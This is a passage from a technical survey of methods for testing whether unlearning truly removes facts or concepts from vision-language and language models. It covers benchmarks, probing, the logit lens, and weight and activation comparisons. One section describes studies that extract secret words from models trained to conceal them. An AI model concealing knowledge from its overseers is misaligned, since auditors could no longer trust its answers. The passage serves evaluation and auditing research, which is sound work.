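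- **Identity reconstruction (IR, 9 questions)** combines clues, for example to find a related person.

Most unlearning methods had little effect. On Qwen3-VL-8B, NPO lowered AA for the five people the model was meant to forget only from 98.6% to 97.1%. R2MU, which redirects internal representations, removed almost everything the fine-tuning had taught, lowering AA to 8.6% for those five people and from 100% to 8.2% for the people the model was meant to remember.

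MMUnlearner was more selective. It updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. These are the results, in percent, for five forgotten people and the version that updates only the language model:

| Model | AA | IA | IB | IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before learning the profiles | 10.5 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| After learning them | 98.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 71.1 |
| After MMUnlearner | 44.8 | 49.1 | 100.0 | 75.6 |
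| Qwen3-VL-8B before learning the profiles | 8.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| After learning them | 98.6 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| After MMUnlearner | 14.3 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 33.3 |

The researchers conclude that relational reconstruction survives when direct answers weaken. Results from the 4-billion-parameter model support this, since AA fell by more than half and IR did not fall. Llama-3.2-11B shows a similar pattern after gradient ascent. Its AA fell from 98.6% to 58.1%, but its IR fell only from 82.2% to 77.8%, still above the 20.0% it scored before learning the profiles.

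The 8-billion-parameter model is a much weaker example of survival. Its IR score was 33.3%, compared with 28.9% on the same 45 questions before it learned anything about these people, a difference of two answers. The study counts it as another case of survival because its IR score is more than twice its AA score.

The study also cites Qwen3-VL-2B, whose AA fell to 44.8% after gradient ascent with a retain term, while IR stayed at 73.3%. The IR baseline for this model is uncertain. Its published scores before it learned the profiles work out at about 27% in the five-person experiment and 57% in the one-person experiment, although both cover the same 540 questions. If 57% is right, all three versions of MMUnlearner brought IR for the five forgotten people to or below the baseline.

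The pattern mostly reverses on the two LLaVA models. After MMUnlearner, IR for the five forgotten people was lower than AA in five of six cases and equal to it in the sixth. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% on IR, compared with 62.2% before it had learned any profiles. Unlearning apparently also suppressed answers that a model with no knowledge of the profiles would get right by guessing.

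A retrained reference model would be a better baseline. The researchers trained one for use in NPO, but their tables don't include its scores. The choice of baseline matters most for relations, because a model retrained without Anna's profile could still correctly answer that she and Maria are friends if Maria's profile stays in the training data and records the friendship.

### Different questions about the same link

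A model can also lose a link in one direction and keep it in the other. The researchers tested pairs of people and attributes that a model could recall in both directions before unlearning. After unlearning with the language-model version of MMUnlearner, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the attribute for 4% of the pairs when asked about the person, but named the person for 60% when asked about the attribute. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost every link from attribute to person but kept 20% of those from person to attribute. Testing only one direction would have missed what remained in one of these models.

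How much a model recalls about a person after unlearning also depends on how the question identifies them. Qwen3-VL-2B recovered 24.6% of the attributes it had known before unlearning when the question used a name, 40.6% with a fingerprint and 55.1% with a face. It recovered 71.0% with at least one of the three, though some of this increase may come from having several chances to guess.

Guessing probably also explains why some attributes seem to survive unlearning so well. On average across the valid MMUnlearner runs, at least one route recovered gender in 100% of cases and medication in 98.7%, but ID numbers in only 30.7%. The correct medication is "None" for 41 of the 60 people. A model could give that answer without remembering anything about the person, but it would be very unlikely to guess an ID number.

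The IB scores have a more basic problem, because the right answer is always "yes". On Qwen3-VL-2B, MMUnlearner raised IB from 42.5% to 92.5% for forgotten people, which the researchers interpret as an increased risk of linking records. But IB also rose from 34.1% to 73.6% for everyone else, so the model may have become more likely to say "yes" in general. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to all 480 questions before it had seen any of these people. Including pairs from different people would have shown whether the models could distinguish them from pairs from the same person.

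The researchers also compared versions of MMUnlearner that update the language model, the vision encoder or both, and none was consistently best. They infer that identity depends on interactions between the visual and linguistic pathways. However, they froze the encoder and projector while teaching the profiles, so everything the models learned about these people went into the language model.

The scores for the encoder version are also hard to explain. A third of the AA questions use only a name, so changing the encoder should not affect them. Qwen3-VL-8B had answered nearly all of these correctly, so its AA should have stayed at about 32% or higher, but it fell to 19.5%. Either the updates reached the language model, or the researchers ran the text questions with a placeholder image. In both cases, the comparison is weak evidence of where the information was.

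### From text to pictures and back

People who request deletion may identify something by name, while later users ask about it with a picture. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem, UNLINK-VL, in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* It covers 250 real entities, including people, landmarks, films and organisations, that the tested model families recognised both by name and by picture. Each fact has two matching questions. For example, one asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows her photograph and asks where the person in the image was born.

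They trained separate models to forget the facts using either text alone or text with pictures, then tested each model with both kinds of question. The test pictures differed from the training pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, with all weights trainable. The falls are relative to accuracy before unlearning.

| Unlearning → test | Facts to forget | Fall | Facts to keep | Fall |
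|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 85.1 → 49.8 | 41.5% | 82.3 → 67.4 | 18.1% |
| Text → picture | 82.6 → 71.0 | 14.0% | 80.8 → 68.9 | 14.7% |
| Picture → picture | 82.6 → 45.2 | 45.3% | 80.8 → 66.1 | 18.2% |
| Picture → text | 85.1 → 62.9 | 26.1% | 82.3 → 69.8 | 15.2% |

Liu and colleagues measure how much of the effect is lost when the test uses the other kind of question. If $V$ is accuracy before unlearning and $F$ is accuracy afterwards, the penalty for going from text to pictures is

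$$\left(1-\frac{F_{\text{text}\to\text{text}}}{V_{\text{text}}}\right)-\left(1-\frac{F_{\text{text}\to\text{picture}}}{V_{\text{picture}}}\right).$$

For NPO, the penalty was 27.4 percentage points from text to pictures and 19.2 points from pictures to text. Across four methods, each used with full training and with a lighter form that adds small trainable modules, the penalty averaged 21.2 points from text to pictures and 12.2 points in the other direction. It was larger from text to pictures in all eight comparisons, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same asymmetry.

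After text-only NPO, accuracy on picture questions fell by about the same proportion for facts the model should keep as for facts it should forget. The other methods also had little or no selective effect from text to pictures, lowering accuracy by at most about three points more for the facts to forget. The small drop on picture questions may therefore be general damage, with hardly any of the intended forgetting carrying over. From pictures to text, accuracy fell clearly more for the facts to forget in every comparison except one of the eight, gradient ascent with full training.

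The asymmetry may be partly because text-only training never runs the vision encoder or projector, so it cannot change them. Training with pictures can change both, as well as the language model that text questions use. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the asymmetry is not universal. When Balaji and colleagues trained models to stop producing harmful content, the effect carried over better from text to pictures than from pictures to text, and its strength depended on how the model combined the two.

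In one example, after text-only NPO, the model said it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born when asked about her by name. When shown her photograph, it correctly answered "West Reading".

UNLINK-VL also includes two-step questions, which might go from a person to their birthplace and then to a fact about that place. After text-only NPO, accuracy on the text versions of these questions fell from 69.7% to 53.1%, a relative drop of 24%, compared with 41.5% for direct questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can recover forgotten facts through relations. The averages are compatible with that, but they don't show that a model that failed a direct question used the same fact to answer a two-step one. Some two-step answers are also easy to guess, such as the country where an American singer was born.

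### Answers decline, but the reasoning still reveals them

A model that writes out its reasoning can reveal a fact before it reaches its final answer. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this by adding reasoning to MLLMU-Bench, the set of fictitious profiles later used to test FASD. They checked each piece of reasoning in two ways. A program looked for the exact forgotten words, such as "Japan", and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged whether the text implied them, for example by saying that the person lives in Tokyo. The leakage score is the average of the two rates:

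$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{explicit}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{implied}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5% of the profiles selected for forgetting. MANU, a method that removes neurons associated with the forget set, reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these profiles from 51.7% to 41.2%. Leakage fell only from 78.5% to 71.5%. The leakage score averages the rates from two checks, so at least one check must still have found the target in at least 71.5% of the reasoning.

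But MANU was the extreme case. With every other training method tested on this model, leakage fell by more points than accuracy. A method that limits changes in the model's behaviour on the retain set, for example, reduced accuracy to 46.8% and leakage to 61.4%. Leakage still stayed above 50% with all of these methods.

These figures also lack a retrained reference model, which might mention "Japan" by chance or because it went through the listed options one by one. MANU reduced mentions of the correct information about people the model should remember, from 81.2% to 70.3%. That drop is larger than the one for the forgotten people, so the small reduction in leakage may not reflect forgetting.

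Li and colleagues' test of their own method, R-MUSE, provides stronger evidence that answers and reasoning can be affected to different degrees. R-MUSE shifts a model's activations while the model writes. On Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a version built only from the activations for final answers reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 46.0%, but leakage only from 82.4% to 76.0%. A version built only from the activations for reasoning reduced accuracy less, to 50.0%, and leakage more, to 62.0%. The full method reduced them to 32.5% and 48.2%. All of these reductions are suppression, because R-MUSE leaves the weights unchanged.

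### A broken link or a lost concept

If a VLM no longer answers questions about a photograph, it may have lost the facts or only the connection between the picture and the facts. The supplement to *VL-Eraser* (2026), a paper on unlearning in VLMs, describes two checks that can help distinguish these cases. The researchers use gradient ascent to make a model forget profiles from MLLMU-Bench, and measure its performance before training and after each pass through the data.

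One check is to ask the same questions in text, without the picture. If the model still answers them, the language model has kept the facts. The other is to replace the trained projector with the original one and show the picture again. If the answers return, the model had lost only the conversion from visual features to the language model's format. In an idealised VLM that uses all three parts to answer questions about a photograph, the results would be:

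| Part that unlearning damaged | Photograph | Name only | Photograph with original projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Projector | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Facts in the language model | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Success in either check is stronger evidence than failure. Unlearning often changes several parts of the model together, so the original projector may no longer work with the altered language model even if both still contain useful information. The text check, like questions in another language, requires that the model could answer before unlearning.

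The measure of success in *VL-Eraser* can understate forgetting. The paper defines "forget quality" as one minus the ratio of performance after unlearning to performance before it, so a value close to 1 is supposed to indicate thorough removal. TOFU's score of the same name is unrelated. Suppose a model originally gets 50% of four-choice questions right and then forgets everything. It will still get about 25% right by guessing, so its forget quality will be only about 0.5. Subtracting the chance level from both scores would correct this.

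### Do the visual features change?

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* examines more directly whether visual information remains after unlearning. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B pictures without a question and took the activations from its last layer. They then trained another network to convert these activations into input for an image generator. For most existing unlearning methods, the generated pictures still showed the visual features of the images that the model was supposed to forget.

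This suggests that visual information about the forgotten subjects often survives unlearning, but the only evidence is example pictures, with no measurement. An image generator can also fill in plausible details that were missing from the activations. And because the activations come from the end of the whole VLM, the pictures cannot show what happened in the vision encoder.

The researchers also compared naming with yes-or-no questions. After a model was trained with NPO to forget three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, it named them correctly in only 1.3% of photographs. But when the question gave the correct name, for example by asking whether the person was Alex Ferguson, the model said "yes" 98.7% of the time. The researchers argue that such a model still recognises the face but avoids the name.

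That may be true, but the right answer was always "yes", as with the IB questions. The same NPO model also named only 3.7% of the people it should have remembered, so it had largely stopped naming anyone. Pairing Ferguson's name with photographs of other people would have shown whether the model could still recognise him.

The paper's own method, HFRU, trains mainly the vision encoder. After the preparatory stage with altered captions, it uses reinforcement learning to penalise the forgotten word and reward a broader one, such as "animal" for "dog". For faces it rewards "sorry", so the model learns, in part, to decline.

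HFRU worked well on pictures of dogs and elephants. The model mentioned the forgotten animal in fewer than 1% of its descriptions, and answered "yes" only 0.5% of the time when asked whether the animal was in the picture. It still answered "yes" for 96.8% of the things it should recognise, so it had not switched to always answering "no". The results were similar for sketches, although the training had used none.

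When the researchers let HFRU update the language model too, HFRU became much worse at forgetting on yes-or-no questions. They suggest that training then had an easier solution, which was to avoid the word without changing the visual features. The good results from training only the encoder support this, since any change in the answers had to come through those features.

But this design also limits what the model can forget. In the dog experiment, the language model stayed frozen, so questions without a picture would get the same answers as before the training. The VLM might call a spaniel "an animal" and deny that the photograph contains a dog, yet still explain in text what a spaniel looks like and how to teach one to fetch.

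## Looking for the concept in the network's internal states

The image generator redrew photographs from a VLM's last layer without asking the model any questions. Several other methods read a network's activations or weights directly, and most produce numbers instead of pictures. These methods require access to the network itself, which users of a commercial model rarely have. What counts as a trace of a concept also differs between methods, and some of these traces appear in models that never learned the concept.

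### Classes that stay separable

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. To test for "dog", they run labelled photographs through the unlearned model, record the activation vector $h(x)$ at one layer, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{dog} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w^\top h(x) + b\big)$$

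matches the labels as closely as possible. The trace is the accuracy of this formula on photographs that were not used to fit it. New photographs are essential because a linear rule in $d$ dimensions can usually reproduce any labelling of up to $d+1$ points. With 512 activations per picture, it could separate 500 photographs perfectly even if someone had labelled them at random.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used linear probes on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The network's feature extractor turns a picture into a vector $\phi(x)$, and its last layer gives each class $k$ the score $w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$. They made networks forget whole classes, froze the feature extractor, and trained a new last layer on pictures of every class, including the forgotten ones. The table gives the new layer's accuracy on the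 forgotten classes, in percent. With their own last layers, the four unlearned networks classified at most 5.5% of the pictures from those classes correctly.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn (random labels, only the most relevant weights) | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
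| SCRUB (pushed away from the original's predictions) | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with a retain term) | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

On CIFAR-10, training on random labels reduced the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the linear probe scored almost as well as on the original network. The probe also scored 77.4% on a reference network retrained without the class. That network had learned features from the other nine classes that also help identify the tenth, and the probe got the remaining information from the labelled pictures used to fit it. Only the excess over the reference score, about 15 points for random labels, is evidence that the network retains something from the forgotten data. SCRUB and NegGrad+ show no excess.

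On CIFAR-100 the retrained network scored higher than the original, and all four unlearned networks scored below it. Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained network's high scores to learned features transferring to new classes, but this doesn't explain why it scored higher than the original. Perhaps pictures of an unfamiliar class produce features that fit none of the 99 familiar classes, and the linear probe can use that poor fit to identify them. The Tiny-ImageNet result is much clearer. Networks unlearned with any of the four methods scored at least 24 points higher on the forgotten classes than a network trained without them.

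To explain how a network with such good features can fail so completely, Gao and colleagues examine the direction of the last layer's weights. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around their mean $\mu_k$, and the weight vector $w_k$ comes to point the same way as that mean, measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$. This is part of a pattern called neural collapse. The misalignment is

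$$\left\lVert \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert} - \frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\lVert \mu_k-\mu_G\rVert} \right\rVert,$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. After unlearning, it stayed small for the retained classes and grew for the forgotten one. They also prove that if neural collapse is complete and the class means don't move, gradient ascent turns the forgotten class's weight vector into $-(1-\gamma)\mu_k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. That vector points directly away from the class's own pictures. Every other class is a better match in direction, so the network never chooses the right one.

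They then applied unlearning to the last layer alone. With random labels on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy still fell to zero and retain accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than the 92.9% from training the whole network. This leaves the original network's features unchanged, so a model can score perfectly on the usual metrics without any change in its representation. Ordinary unlearning can change the features, however. NegGrad+ must have done so, since the linear probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 67.1%.

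Their remedy ties each $w_k$ to the class mean, so that the last layer stays aligned with the features. Applied to UNSIR, which disrupts the forgotten class with specially generated noise and then repairs the network, the remedy lowered the linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%. The tied versions scored lower than the retrained network in 19 of 30 comparisons, although Gao and colleagues describe them as consistently lower. The tied version of random labels still identified the forgotten CIFAR-10 class correctly 80.7% of the time. UNSIR's 31.2% is far below the retrained network's 77.4%, which is also a failure under the retraining definition.

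### Controls for a linear probe

Since a linear probe is trained on labels, its accuracy partly reflects what it learned from them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, published in 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of classifier on an arbitrary task and subtracting its accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

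In their control task, each word receives a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so the classifier can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A tester could do the same with pictures by randomly dividing a hundred kinds of animal and object into groups A and B. If a linear probe learns to distinguish A from B as well as it learns to distinguish dogs from everything else, its success with dogs is only weak evidence of how the network organises images.

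A control task can't replace the retrained reference, because the two rule out different explanations. Dogs look alike, so a network trained on everything except dogs would probably still separate them from teapots far better than it separates A from B. Its selectivity would be high even though it had never learned the concept of a dog.

The same problem can arise with text. *Suppression is not Deletion* uses four unlearning methods to try to make code models forget deprecated library functions, and finds that linear probes can still distinguish deprecated from current usage. But if the function's name is in the model's input, a model that never learned which version was deprecated might also encode the difference.

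### Reading a layer as words

Testers need to know which concept they are looking for before they can train a linear probe. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, has no such requirement. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix $W_U$ to give every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step early, to the activations $h_\ell$ of a middle layer:

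$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The trace is a high probability for the target word. If "dog" is near the top of the list in a middle layer and almost absent at the end, later layers have probably pushed it down. The method assumes that middle layers encode words in the same format as the last one, which is often untrue of early layers, so a list without "dog" is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

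A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a format of its own. Researchers train it on a large collection of the model's activations to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. In a simple version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

and training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ with few non-zero entries in $f$. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The trace of "dog" is activity in a feature whose texts are about dogs. But a concept may be spread over many features, or have none that anyone would recognise. An autoencoder trained on the original model may also fit the unlearned one badly, in which case an inactive dog feature could simply mean that the dictionary is out of date.

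The logit lens and sparse autoencoders have both recovered a word that a model was trained to avoid. In *Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B to play the party game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "ship", without saying it. The word appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints. Largely automated procedures based on each method were effective at finding the secret words.

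Because the testers knew the right answer, this is a much better check on the read-outs than most unlearning experiments provide. But it is a favourable case, since a model can hardly give good hints about a ship without using the concept, whereas a model trained not to talk about ships may not activate it. The hints are also meant to let a reader guess the word, so an ordinary copy of Gemma that processed them might have "ship" in its middle layers too. Comparing the two models would show how much of the signal comes from the text.

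Methods that used only the models' text also found the secret in this experiment. In a second paper from 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues tried to extract several kinds of hidden information, and writing the start of the model's answer for it was among the most effective techniques. When a model suppresses a word it is actively using, a well-chosen question may recover it as effectively as an internal read-out.

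### Told not to think of it

An instruction can also leave a concept in a model's activations without any sign of it in the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He found a direction for each word by taking the activations from a prompt about it and subtracting the average activations from prompts about other words. He then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the model's activations as it wrote the sentence.

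The match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but in both cases it was above the baseline from unrelated words. In the newest models tested, the match faded to the baseline by the last layers, so the word was present in the middle of the network without appearing in the output. The written sentence was the same in both conditions, so the text alone could not have shown which instruction the model had received.

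Both prompts mention aquariums, however, and a language model can draw on earlier words of the prompt at every step. The mention alone may explain what remains under the prohibition, but it cannot explain the difference between the two conditions, since the word appears in both.

When a VLM is told to avoid a list of concepts that includes "dog", the list itself may produce a dog signal in the activations, even if the picture shows a sheep. A tester who finds this signal would therefore need the grey-square control here too.

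### An activation signature, and a score from the output

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, use a direction of this kind to make models forget people. They average the activations for prompts about one person, subtract the average for other prompts, and call the result the person's activation signature. Their method, ERUF, shrinks the part of the activations that lies along the signature. It then trains the model to give the resulting answers without this intervention.

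They judge the result with two measures. Subject Mention Rate is the share of answers that contain the person's name. EL10 takes up to ten words associated with the person, adds up the probability the model gives them over the first ten steps of its answer, and divides by the same sum before unlearning:

$$\mathrm{EL10} = \frac{\text{probability of associated words after unlearning}}{\text{probability of associated words before unlearning}}.$$

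If the name appears in at most 5% of answers, Mahmood and colleagues call the outcome representation-level attenuation when EL10 is below 1 and obfuscation when it is above 1. If the name appears in more than 5% of answers, they call the outcome instability.

Measuring associated words as well as the name reveals failures that the name alone would not show. After ERUF, Llama-3.1-8B named the person in 1.1% of answers and had an EL10 of 0.05. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model never gave the name, but its EL10 was 3.06, meaning the associated words had become three times as probable as before. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the name in 3.3% of answers and had an EL10 of 11.0.

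Mahmood and colleagues calculate EL10 from next-word probabilities, which are the model's output, although they treat it as a proxy for internal activation. Like repeated sampling, it is a sensitive behavioural test, and it picks up words the model nearly produced. ERUF's training also penalises the probability of words in the person's name, and EL10 can include those words. When they removed that penalty in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, EL10 rose from 0.07 to 1.28. A low EL10 is therefore partly what the training was designed to produce, whatever happened inside the network.

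Mahmood and colleagues also measured how far the hidden activations moved. On Llama-3.1-8B, activations for prompts about forgotten people shifted 5.9 times as far as activations for harmless prompts, which is hard to explain by general damage. But activations can move without losing information. Adversarial questions still recovered some information in 20.2% of cases, down from 63.9% before unlearning, and the rate was about a third for multilingual prompts and for prompts that pressed the model to answer. The researchers therefore claim that unlearning weakened the information, but not that it deleted it.

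### Comparing the network before and after

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) ask whether the size of such a shift predicts the return of forgotten material. They made Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. Their six main methods were three forms of gradient ascent, two of NPO, and training on random labels. They checked the findings on four other methods, including RMU. They compared each model before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a brief relearning to test whether the loss was reversible.

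Their four diagnostics are as follows:

- **PCA similarity.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. The score is the cosine between this direction before and after unlearning.
- **PCA shift.** This is the movement of the layer's average activation $\bar h_i$ along the two main directions of the original model, $c_{i,1}$ and $c_{i,2}$. Averaging its length over all $L$ layers gives the mean PCA distance:

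$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\big(\Delta \bar h_i^\top c_{i,1}\big)^2 + \big(\Delta \bar h_i^\top c_{i,2}\big)^2}.$$

- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning, with the averages subtracted. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

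where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the inputs keep the same pattern of similarities to one another.

- **Fisher information.** This measures how sensitive the model's prediction loss is to each weight, as TRIAGE does.

After a single deletion request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in almost every layer, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting is "catastrophic" if performance on the retain set also collapses, and "irreversible" if relearning does not restore performance on the forget set. A hundred successive requests caused reversible or irreversible collapse, depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step). The table gives results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, whose forget accuracy was originally 78.9%. Each cell shows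 the value after unlearning, then after relearning on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance, forget set | Mean PCA distance, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 9.6 → 2.1 | 6.9 → 1.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 133.2 → 104.6 | 121.5 → 95.3 |

A model with lower accuracy on the material to be forgotten after unlearning can still recover more of it through relearning. Xu and colleagues tested gradient ascent with an added retain term. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on this material fell to 3.6% but returned to 81.2% after relearning. At the highest rate, it fell only to 9.7% and was 2.2% after relearning.

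A large distance suggests permanent damage, but the damage in the bottom row extended to the retain set. That set moved nearly as far as the forget set, and its accuracy was also close to zero before and after relearning. The model had lost the abstracts and code along with nearly everything else.

Models with almost the same PCA distance can also differ in whether they recover. Xu and colleagues also tested WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, which they call seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. The mean PCA distance was 11.8, almost the same as in the middle row of the table, where the loss was fully reversible. But the WAGLE model relearned from part of the retain set, not from the forget set, and in the main experiments even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. This comparison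 supports Xu and colleagues' decision to limit the prediction to a fixed amount and source of relearning data.

The measures can fail to detect a loss or indicate one that did not happen. If a layer adds the same constant vector to all its activations, the PCA distance can become arbitrarily large even though the inputs are as easy to distinguish as before. CKA is unaffected by such a shift but can be misleading in other ways. Suppose 99% of a layer's variance lies along one direction, and the remaining 1% lies along an uncorrelated direction that separates dogs from everything else. Deleting the dog direction leaves CKA at 0.99995. Multiplying the dog component by ten instead lowers CKA to 0.71, although no information is lost. CKA mostly measures changes to the largest differences among inputs, and a single concept is seldom one of them.

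These distances are also measured from the original model, because nobody retrained Yi-6B without the forget set. Xu and colleagues conclude that durable erasure requires substantial representational change. That can't be true of requests like the one to remove the family's fifty photographs, which should hardly change the model. Some of the change may also come from the procedure rather than from lost content, since Chen and colleagues, in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning leaves its own detectable traces in internal representations.

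### Looking in the weights

Activations exist only while a model processes an input, so reading them depends on choosing inputs that bring the concept up. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, which Hong, Yu and colleagues published in 2024, looked for concepts in the weights instead. Certain layers of a language model produce their output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

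$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

where the input determines the coefficients $a_j$ and the vectors $v_j$ are part of the weights. Multiplying a $v_j$ by $W_U$, as in the logit lens, shows which words it promotes. For some vectors these words all belong to one subject. To check that such a vector mattered, the researchers damaged it with noise and tested whether the model then failed questions about that subject while still answering others.

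The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept them from being activated. They reduced the coefficient $a_j(x)$ for the tested questions but left $v_j$ in place, so another input could still raise the coefficient. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model much harder to manipulate into revealing it.

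An unchanged vector is good evidence that the model retains something that can be activated. A changed or missing vector is much weaker evidence that the concept is gone, because the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers found a clear vector, and a model may also store the same facts in other layers. In a VLM, the result also depends on which component is tested. Checking only the vision encoder of the HFRU model from the dog experiment would reveal little sign of dogs, though the untouched language model could still describe them.

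### Knowing an answer without giving it

All these traces raise the question of when information inside a model amounts to knowledge of a fact. *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues in 2025, offers a definition that applies equally to outputs and internal states. For a question $q$, take every pair $(a, \tilde a)$ of a correct and an incorrect answer, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with the help of the model. Knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

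$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs. If five are in the right order, $K$ is 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5.

A score is external if it uses only the model's outputs, such as the probability of each answer or the probability of "true" when the model is asked whether an answer is right. It is internal if it uses the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise correct answers and tested it on other questions. Across three open models, the probe's $K$ was on average about 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. In some cases, the internal score ranked every correct answer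 above every wrong one, but the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody had applied unlearning to these models. If an unlearned model's internal score is higher than its external score, the gap may therefore have existed before unlearning, so a tester should measure both scores before and after. If unlearning lowers the external score and leaves the internal one unchanged, the fact has become more hidden. The definition also depends on which external scores researchers use, since a better way of questioning the model could draw out knowledge that had counted as hidden. A linear probe may also recognise answers that are plausible in general, such as "None" for a person's medication. Comparison with a retrained reference model would show how often this happens.

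Even a trace found with good controls may play no part in the model's answers. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations by deleting the directions that linear classifiers relied on. They then checked whether the model's word predictions changed. A classifier's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. Similarly, in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the features separate the forgotten classes well, but the last layer no longer turns that separation into the right label. A read-out can detect such information, but researchers have to change the activations or the weights and test the answers again to find out whether the network can still use it.

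## Trying to bring the concept back

Under a causal version of the internal definition, the information is gone only if no small change to the network restores the target. Testers can alter the activations, train the weights a little further, or store the weights with fewer digits, then test the network again. They need to state a limit for "small", such as ten labelled photographs and 100 training steps.

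The test also needs a control, since a model that never learned the target may gain from the same intervention. Let $A_M(i)$ be the forget accuracy of model $M$ after intervention $i$, and let $I$ be the set of interventions within the limit. The unlearned model $U$ has forgotten the target with respect to $I$ if

$$A_U(i) \le A_R(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in I,$$

where $R$ never learned the target and goes through the same intervention. The retrained reference is the usual choice for $R$. This condition has the same form as the behaviourist one, with interventions in place of probes, and the same weakness, because nobody can try them all.

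### Measuring a head start

When the intervention is further training, speed is more informative than the final score, because both models will learn the target eventually. Let $T_M$ be the number of steps that model $M$ needs to reach a chosen accuracy. The head start is

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{T_U}{T_R},$$

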